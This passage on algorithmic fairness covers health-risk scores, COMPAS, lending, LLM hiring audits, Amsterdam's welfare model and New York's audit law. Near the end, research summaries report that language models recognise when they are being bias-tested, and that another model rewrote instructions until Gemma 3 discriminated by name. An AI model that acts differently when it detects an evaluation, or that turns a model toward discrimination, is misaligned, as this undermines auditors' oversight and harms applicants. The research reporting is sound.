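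In principle, engineers could program a computer with all of Petrov's reasons, but they could not test it properly. The breast-screening software described earlier had data from thousands of real cancers, but nobody has data on real nuclear attacks, so engineers cannot measure how often a system would miss one or learn from its past mistakes. Its estimates would rest on simulations by people who have never seen an attack either.

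The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if a nuclear strike had killed the leadership, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to act.

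These are political promises with no inspections behind them, and the US-Chinese one covers only the final decision. A president may have about ten minutes to respond to a warning. If software decides which sensor readings to show and how much confidence to assign them, the president is in the same position as the officer with a label and a blurred picture. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI is displacing human judgment in the nuclear domain too, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026). The 2022 commitment gives better protection because it also covers the information behind a decision, such as the warning Petrov had to judge.

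## How unfair treatment arises and how it is measured

Even when a person is in charge of a decision, mistakes can fall more heavily on some groups than on others. The fraud model in the first worked example wrongly flags 490 of 9,800 honest claimants, or 5%. If 1,800 of the 9,800 were born abroad and received 290 of the wrong flags, the model would wrongly flag 16% of honest claimants born abroad and 2.5% of the others, with the overall rate still at 5%.

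Unfair treatment can arise without anyone intending it. The developers may have chosen to predict the wrong thing, their records may reflect old prejudices, or the system's own decisions may have shaped the data it learns from.

### Cost as a measure of illness

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides, *dissecting algorithmic bias*, one such software program reaches 70 million patients a year. The software gives each patient a risk score, and a high score puts the patient on a fast track to the extra help.

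Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the software's risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

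The software predicted the cost of each patient's care well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same problem, notes that it did so equally well for Black and white patients. But the hospitals wanted to know who was ill, and cost is a poor guide to illness when some people get less care than others. For example, patients who can't take a day off work to see a specialist don't incur the cost of the visit. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the software gave them lower scores.

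Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, Black patients would get 465 instead of 177, so 288 places had been going to people who needed them less.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one program at one academic medical centre, so the figures may differ elsewhere. The mechanism probably applies more widely, because the industry typically predicted cost. A hospital could have checked every year whether the software predicted costs accurately for each race and found nothing wrong.

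### Past decisions as the right answers

A model learns from past cases with known outcomes, called labels. Many labels record what an official did, such as make an arrest. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that researchers who study reoffending can observe only the offenders whom the police catch. American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many thieves who stole again appear in the data as people who did not.

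Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people in each of two districts steal something, and the police catch 30% of the thieves in one district and 15% in the other. The arrest records will list 90 thieves per 1,000 people in the first district and 45 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate residents of the first district as twice as risky. Testing it on more arrest records would seem to confirm these ratings, because those records also reflect the unequal catch rates.

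Other labels have similar problems. A hiring model trained on a firm's past choices learns what the firm's managers liked. In medicine, clinicians' judgment and the resources available to them influence which patients receive a diagnosis, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*.

### Proxies, thin data and one threshold for everyone

Deleting race or gender from the data often achieves little, because other features can act as proxies for them. US regulators estimate borrowers' race from surnames and addresses when they check lenders. Language models can also infer identity from ordinary prose. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which the wording of anonymised résumés revealed demographic identity to all nine models tested. Removing every proxy is rarely practical, because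 some proxies are also useful. A postcode, for example, may indicate both the flood risk to a mortgaged house and the owner's likely ethnicity.

A model also learns least about the groups with the fewest cases. *Toward equitable digital health* gives the example of software trained mainly at large urban hospitals, which may perform poorly for rural patients. Such a failure barely changes overall accuracy. If a model is wrong for 30% of a group that makes up 2% of patients, and for 5% of everyone else, its total error rate is 5.5%.

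More data helps only if the measurements are accurate. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate for some racial groups. Any model that uses their readings is affected by this error, no matter how many patients' data it is trained on.

Even with good data, one threshold can treat two groups differently if the same score corresponds to a different level of risk in each. COMPAS, a tool that many US courts have used, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, 61.2% of the men it rated high-risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A judge who treated every high score alike would be too harsh on the women. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, offered a separate test for women, but the county did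 not use it.

### Systems that produce their own evidence

Once a system is in use, its decisions affect the data it receives next. Suppose crime is equally common in two districts, but six of a town's ten patrols work in the first and four in the second. If each patrol records five offences a week, they will record 30 in the first district and 20 in the second. Software that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime will keep sending six to the first district and four to the second, and each week's figures will appear to justify the split. If the software instead moved one patrol a week to the district with more recorded crime, the second district would have no patrols after four weeks.

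Hiring software can have the same problem. Kaya and Bogers explain that Jobindex, the Danish job portal, trained its recommendation software on the replies of candidates its recruiters had contacted. The software therefore learned nothing directly from candidates recruiters had always passed over. Even among the 1.35 million candidates contacted during the study, fewer than three in ten replied.

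### Who gains from a mistake

A mistake that harms one group often benefits another, whose members have little reason to complain. The 288 healthier patients in the care programme presumably never knew they had taken sicker patients' places, and thieves in the district with fewer patrols were less likely to be caught.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found an unexpected advantage at a large American online lender. The lender's software approved and priced loans without human involvement and did not use race or gender. The researchers had data on 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including every variable the lender used to estimate risk, but had to infer each borrower's probable race and gender.

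They compared profits between groups. If a lender prices risk correctly, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay should make up for their defaults, so loans to every group should earn about the same. But loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned 8.3–8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Black borrowers and men paid too little interest for the risk they posed, and women paid too much.

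Comparing default rates would have been less informative. Suppose a lender correctly accepts everyone with less than a 10% risk of default. If most of the accepted applicants in one group have a risk near 2% and most in another have a risk near 9%, the groups will default at very different rates even though the lender applied the same rule to both.

The lender withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built a model from the same variables. The model underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. One possible reason is that the permitted variables leave out relevant factors, such as relatives who can help in a bad month. Adding race and gender to the model would correct the error, but US law forbids lenders to use them. The researchers estimate that adding them would also lower the approval rate for Black applicants by three percentage points and raise it for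 women by 1.5 points.

The women who overpaid have the clearest complaint. Black borrowers got cheaper credit, though a lender that underestimates risk may also approve loans people cannot repay. The profit comparison covers only loans the lender made, so it can't show whether the lender wrongly rejected good applicants from any group.

### Four measures

Researchers have proposed dozens of measures of fairness. Most disputes involve four kinds.

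| Measure | What to calculate | Fair if |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | People selected ÷ everyone in the group | The groups' rates are equal |
| Error rates | False positive rate (FPR): people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone without the trait. False negative rate (FNR): people missed ÷ everyone with the trait | Both rates are equal across groups |
| Calibration | People with the trait ÷ everyone who received a given score | The same score means the same risk in each group |
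| Paired test | Approval rate with one name − approval rate for the same files with another name | The difference is zero |

Selection rates are the easiest measure to calculate because they do not require knowing who was qualified. The 0.70 figure for Jobindex's software was the ratio of women's selection rate to men's, and many legal tests also use such ratios. But a low ratio can result from discrimination or from a real difference between the applicants, and a ratio of 1 does not show that the software chose the right people within each group.

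When a system gives a flag instead of a score, the nearest equivalent to calibration is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right. In the benefits example, the PPV was about 25%.

Calibration can hide discrimination. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a district repay their loans. If a lender ignores their incomes and estimates that each of them has a 67% chance of repaying, its scores are perfectly calibrated. But if it lends only to people with a score above 80%, it refuses everyone in the district, including the reliable borrowers, and it could do this on purpose.

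### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, which used them mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Reporters checked whether police had arrested each defendant for a new offence within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The rates below come from their counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

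| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more (selection rate) | 59% | 35% |
| Scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored 4 or less, among those who reoffended (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored 5 or more (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a score of 5 or more. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low score, a kind of unfair advantage that people rarely complain about. Northpointe replied that a score of 5 or more was right about equally often for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were well calibrated by race.

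Differences in age and criminal record explain only part of the gap in false positives. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of scoring above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7.

ProPublica also mistakenly kept some reoffenders in its data whom it had followed for less than two years, while dropping similar people who had not reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the true reoffending rate at 36.2%, not 45.1%. The correction barely changes the two error rates, because each is a share of only the reoffenders or only the non-reoffenders. But it lowers the PPV, the share of high scores that were right, from 61% to about 52% across all defendants. The accusation therefore largely holds, but the tool looks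 less useful than either side had assumed.

### Why the measures conflict

Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about the numbers because of simple arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who will reoffend. The tool flags two kinds of people:

- those who will reoffend, who make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and
- those who won't, who make up (1 − p) × FPR of the group.

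PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV, which gives:

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Take a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30%, and 1,000 people in each group:

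| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

In both groups, 70% of the people the tool flags go on to reoffend, and the tool flags 70% of those who reoffend. But among people who don't reoffend, those in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second. This can happen even if the tool doesn't use race as an input.

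Equalising the error rates instead makes a flag mean something different in each group. If both groups had an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 30%, the tool would wrongly flag 100 people in the first group and 160 in the second. About 78% of flags in the first group would be right, but only 47% in the second. A judge who knew this would have reason to take flags in the second group less seriously, and so to treat people with the same flag differently because of their group.

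Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. If two groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). In this example the difference is 30 points × 0.5, or 15 points. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the tool's flags are no better than chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) identifies the same two exceptions.

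### What the theorem does and does not rule out

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. A score that is calibrated within each group cannot also give equal average scores to the groups' reoffenders and equal average scores to their non-reoffenders, unless the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a panel of judges who estimate risk by instinct would not avoid the conflict.

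The theorem allows all three measures to be approximately equal across groups when base rates are fairly close. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%. If both have a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30%, their false positive rates are 30% and 20%. If the first group instead has a PPV of 72.5% and an FNR of 32.5%, and the second has 67.5% and 27.5%, the false positive rates become 25.6% and 23.3%. Each measure then differs by at most five points between the groups. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that many models can meet such margins, and confirmed this on five real datasets. Having fewer places to fill can make the margins easier to meet.

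The same adjustment helps much less when the base rates are 50% and 20%, leaving a 17-point gap in false positive rates. Whether the conflict matters in practice therefore depends mostly on how far apart the groups' base rates are.

A more accurate tool also narrows the gap in false positive rates. With a PPV of 90% and an FNR of 10%, groups with base rates of 50% and 20% have false positive rates of 10% and 2.5%, so the gap falls from 22.5 points to 7.5. An agency that blames the theorem for a large gap should therefore have to show that it could not predict more accurately.

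The theorem also takes the base rates as given. In the two districts with equal numbers of thieves, the conflict exists only because the police catch more of them in one district. In the care programme, the fault was predicting cost. Predicting illness instead would have helped sick patients without sacrificing any measure of fairness they cared about.

Base rates can also change in response to decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows that if people react to penalties and rewards, an institution can sometimes equalize two groups' base rates and so satisfy both error-rate and PPV tests. But it may have to attach different consequences to the same decision, such as a larger fine for one group than for another, which many people would find less fair than the original gap.

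### Whose errors count

No formula can settle which fairness measure to give up, because each protects different people. Equal false positive rates protect people who would not have reoffended. Equal false negative rates protect future victims from a tool that is more lenient to one group's offenders. Calibration protects the judge, who needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant. Penn and Patty point out that the statistical measures don't specify whose errors matter or how much harm each error does.

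The type of decision can help in choosing a measure of fairness. When a flag leads to jail, false positives deserve the most attention, since an innocent person is jailed because of how other members of their group behave. When a flag leads to help, such as tutoring for a pupil who may fail, the main concern is people who need help but aren't flagged. In hiring, some people prefer equal selection rates because they think differences in qualifications result from earlier unfairness. Others reply that a better-qualified applicant should not lose a job to correct a wrong that someone else committed.

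Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS lowered its false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate while keeping PPV equal, it would miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, compared with 28% now. Many of the extra victims would probably be Black too. She suggests that letting PPV differ may be better in some cases, for instance by using a different threshold for each group, but then two defendants with the same score could get different results because of their race. A legislature is better placed to make that choice than a software company, but in Broward County the choice was built into the software.

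### Changing only the name

A paired test can be run without data on outcomes, such as the two years of arrest records used to measure COMPAS's error rates. The tester copies an application, changes only the name or another sign of group membership, and compares the two answers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A study of 108 large US companies published in 2022 still found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points.

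Researchers can run the same test on a language model thousands of times in a day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles matched to real US job advertisements and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured the white candidate in 953 pairs and the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, which is larger than the gap among the companies. The model also favoured men by 1.9 points.

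None of the models released since then significantly favoured white names or men. Nine of the 13 favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, though two of those gaps could be due to chance. Most also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on either measure. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers at first overcorrected for bias and have since become more precise. That is plausible, but only one model in the test dates from 2023, and two Meta models released four months apart in 2024 had gaps of 3.0 and 0.2 points.

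A three-percentage-point gap is small compared with the effect of a weak résumé, but if a company used that model to screen 50,000 white applicants, it would approve about 1,500 fewer than if the same applicants had Black names. This is unequal treatment whichever group the model favours.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found less unfair treatment. They sent five newer models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, varying only the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for multiple testing. In hiring, shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 points. Black applicants were rated about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was also not significant after the correction.

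Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by one point in the first, but they differ in almost everything else. Gao and colleagues used thousands of job advertisements, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 invented profiles for each kind of decision. The second study had limited power to detect small effects. In hiring, it could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported, but not in lending or emergency care.

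That earlier study, on charitable aid, is the closest of these tests to a decision about benefits. As Vohra and Ravikiran describe it, the same models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of these claimants when ranking appeals side by side. The reversal did not appear in hiring, lending or emergency care. The order of the list affected rankings about as much as race did, or more, and candidates listed first gained 0.11 places on average.

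Models can also detect when they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models the purpose of a plain side-by-side comparison, they identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models always ranked the identical candidates as ties, but they also did so when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence about race. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models mentioned a test without prompting only 2% of the time, which makes those results more trustworthy.

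Audit results also depend on which signal of race or gender the auditor uses. A model that is unaffected by names may still be affected by how an applicant writes. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect and explicit statements of race or gender. Assuming the direction shown by most signals is correct, an auditor who relied on only one would get the direction of the gap wrong in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

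In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3, an open Google model, on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and found no racial gap in approvals. But the applicant's name still changed the model's internal calculations, and the difference grew through most of its layers. When the researchers multiplied that difference and added it back at a sensitive layer, nearly all the affected decisions flipped. Another model could also rewrite the instructions until Gemma 3 discriminated against applicants with Black names, even though the instructions never told it to.

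The multipliers ranged from 5 to 40, far beyond ordinary use, so the experiment does not show that the model discriminates against real applicants. The rewritten instructions are a more practical worry, because a bank that tested the model with one set of instructions could not assume the result still held after changing them.

A paired test also detects only one source of unfairness. Hiring software that marks down career breaks may select fewer women even if it gives identical scores to applications that differ only in having a male or female name. The care-management software would probably have passed a test that changed only the patient's race, because the disparity came from years of lower spending recorded elsewhere in the file.

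## Reducing unfair treatment before and during use

A developer who finds that software treats one group worse can change what the model predicts, its training data, the features it uses, or the score that triggers action. The developer can also look for another model that is just as accurate, or abandon the system. Every repair has drawbacks, and one of the simplest is often illegal.

### Changing the target or the records

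The care-management software described earlier predicted cost instead of illness. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with its maker to predict a mixture of health and cost, the extra illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%. This repair is difficult because the data are hard to get. Hospitals have a bill for every patient but no equally complete record of who is ill. An employer that wants to predict job performance instead of its managers' past hiring choices may wait a year for results, and will have them only for people it hired.

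If the target is right but the records are skewed, developers can reweight the records, changing how much the model learns from each past case. Suppose a city has 1,000 files from past benefit investigations, 400 on people born abroad and 600 on others. Investigators found errors in 240 files from each group, which is 60% of the files on people born abroad and 40% of the rest. The developer counts each file with errors as 0.8 of a file for people born abroad and 1.2 files for others, and each error-free file as 1.3 and 0.87 files, respectively. After this weighting, errors make up 48% of each group's files, so the model learns from data with no overall link between birthplace and errors.

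Whether this helps depends on why the groups differed. If investigators used to search the files of people born abroad more thoroughly, reweighting removes a false pattern. If people born abroad really made more errors, perhaps because the form was only in Dutch, the model will now miss some of those errors. The records alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

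Deleting a protected attribute works when software uses it directly. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a tutoring company settled a case with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US workplace discrimination law, over a claim that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Removing age from such a rule would end the age-based rejections.

Deleting a trait such as sex achieves much less when a model learns from data, because proxies for the trait remain. Suppose 70% of women and 30% of men in an applicant pool share some feature, such as a hobby or a type of degree. Guessing an applicant's sex from that feature alone is correct 70% of the time. With nine independent features of the same strength, going by the majority is correct 90% of the time. If a developer removes four of them, the remaining five still give the correct answer 84% of the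 time, and the model loses any information the four provided about the applicant's ability.

Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using postcodes as proxies for protected groups, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. Compliance with the ban is easy to check, but the ban does not cover other proxies. The same law also prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whichever features it uses.

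Deleting sex or race from the data can even make matters worse. The online lender that overcharged women could not legally use gender, even though doing so would have corrected its estimates. An organisation that never records sex or race also cannot find out whether its software treats the groups differently.

### One cut-off or two

Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a hiring test, and 60 men and 40 women score above the cut-off. Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives 40% ÷ 60%, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls this "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal standard for discrimination.

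The employer could lower the cut-off for women until 60 of them passed, which would raise the ratio to 1. But some women would then advance with scores that disqualified men. Since 1991, US law has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Discarding the results can also be illegal. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that New Haven, Connecticut, had discriminated against mostly white firefighters when it threw out a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well. In 1995 the EU's top court also ruled against a German law that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented.

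An employer can usually lower the cut-off for everyone. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a cut-off that 84 men pass would let through about 69 women, for a ratio of 0.82. The employer would then have about 153 people to interview instead of 100.

Changing which candidates the software selects may not change who gets the job. Kaya and Bogers cite a study in which people chose from gender-balanced lists of candidates. Balancing the lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but the bias persisted where the people choosing had strong preferences.

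### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than another has a disparate impact. In New York State, an employer can defend such a rule by showing that it relates to the job and the business needs it. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the employer must also show that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. Searching for a fairer model therefore has legal as well as moral value.

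The search often succeeds because many different models can be almost equally accurate. A developer can train 100 versions with different settings, discard any that are noticeably less accurate, and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups. The extra computing usually costs little.

The main danger is choosing a model that scored well by chance. Suppose all 100 versions have a true ratio of 0.75, and limited test data give each result an independent random error of about 0.05. The best of the 100 will then appear to have a ratio of around 0.87, but will fall back to 0.75 with real applicants. The developer needs to check the chosen model on data that were not used to choose it. Gerchick and colleagues mention a deliberate version of this mistake, "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models with the most favorable figures.

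### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried several of these fixes on one system, then abandoned the system. Caseworkers there decide which welfare applications need investigating. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to take over that first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a higher share of cases, which it projected would save €2.4 million a year. It had good reason to be careful, because the public learned that same year that the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The scandal led the government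 to resign in 2021.

The safeguards were extensive:

- The model used 15 features and left out gender, nationality and age. Its designers also avoided postcodes.
- It belonged to a type that shows how each feature affects the score.
- The city assessed its effects on privacy and human rights, and took advice from its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte, which all approved.
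- Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for the system, one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third made the final decision. Staff also had training on automation bias.

One group the city consulted, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates called the Participation Council, wanted it to stop. The council wrote in March 2022 that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had removed some features in response to the council's criticism, but it continued.

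Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results, which differ sharply depending on the measure used.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
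| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch group and 47% of the Dutch group needed investigating, so the measures were bound to conflict. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones, even though the model never used nationality.

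The city then reweighted the records by nationality, and this gap almost disappeared. It did not try to correct other gaps. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, as did the gap in how often a flag was wrong. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first version's pattern.

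Lighthouse Reports convincingly explains the extra flags. More than half of the training files had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model greatly overestimated how many people needed investigation. A higher threshold could have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for some of it. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men. An unbiased model would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

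Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for one group can hide unfairness to combinations of groups, such as migrant women. The pilot was too small to check this. Five yes-or-no characteristics create 32 combinations, which leaves an average of 50 applicants in each.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Staff had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent around €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

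Amsterdam's model was unfair despite the city's good intentions, but those intentions helped the city discover the problem. The city measured the bias, published what it was doing and stopped within months. Lighthouse Reports found that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias and that Rotterdam had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

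Amsterdam had tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. When the city stopped the pilot, applicants went back to being assessed by caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. *The Limits of Ethical AI* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, argues that the aim should be to do better than the existing procedure, and by that standard a biased model can still be worth using.

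Smart Check also failed that test, since it led to more people being investigated for no clear gain. But the comparison is weak because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If caseworkers had separately screened the same 1,600 applications, the city would have known which process was fairer.

### What an audit can detect

An outside auditor can test software with invented applicants or real ones. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests AI agents with invented profiles and describes its test as a screen before use, not a compliance audit. The test can show whether a name changes a decision, but only data on real applicants show how many people from each group pass. It also checks whether an agent demands more evidence from candidates in some groups, which current hiring audits don't examine.

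Audits of real applicants need large samples. If ten men and ten women apply and the software selects six men and four women, the ratio is again 0.67. If it had selected one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 1. The table shows how often software that gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, regardless of sex, would fail the four-fifths rule by luck.

| Applicants of each sex | Chance of failing |
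|---|---|
| 10 | 56% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | Almost none |

With large samples, the rule has the opposite weakness and can miss gaps that are not due to luck. If software selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, which passes, but luck would almost never produce that gap, and about 500 women lose out because of it. The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If 95% of men and 80% of women pass a screen, the ratio of pass rates is 0.84, which also passes, although women are four times as likely to be rejected.

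Auditors who check individual decisions have a similar problem in choosing how much bias should trigger a review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another, and recommends setting a new one for each employer.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers must hire an independent auditor every year, publish selection rates and ratios by sex and race, and tell candidates that they use the software. The software doesn't have to pass the four-fifths rule or any other test.

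In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may still have been following the law, which covers software only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Only one of two employers using identical software might therefore need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't check that decision. Publishing a bad result could also lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines.

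Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Every ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison involving race, rather than sex alone.

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose software selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of the white applicants, for a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Black and all rejected, the true ratio would be 0.6. Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the audits' ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% under a milder one. Some auditors used invented test data, and at least one generated applicants' scores at random, which reveals nothing about the software.

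Even complete data can mislead, because for software that scores candidates the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women do, which gives a passing ratio of 0.82. If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread and the employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates, it will interview about 6.3% of the men and 3.7% of the women, a ratio of about 0.6.

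Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same group. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

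The agency accepted most of the recommendations and has since gained a new commissioner. It plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The law firm lists the audit law among the agency's tools but doesn't mention any case brought under it.

### Where the law is heading

In the United States, federal and state policy on disparate impact are diverging. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in December the Justice Department ended disparate-impact liability for organisations that receive federal funding. Rejected applicants can still sue employers under the Civil Rights Act, which the order did not repeal, but they lose the help of an agency that can demand company records. New York State wrote disparate impact into its own employment law in December.

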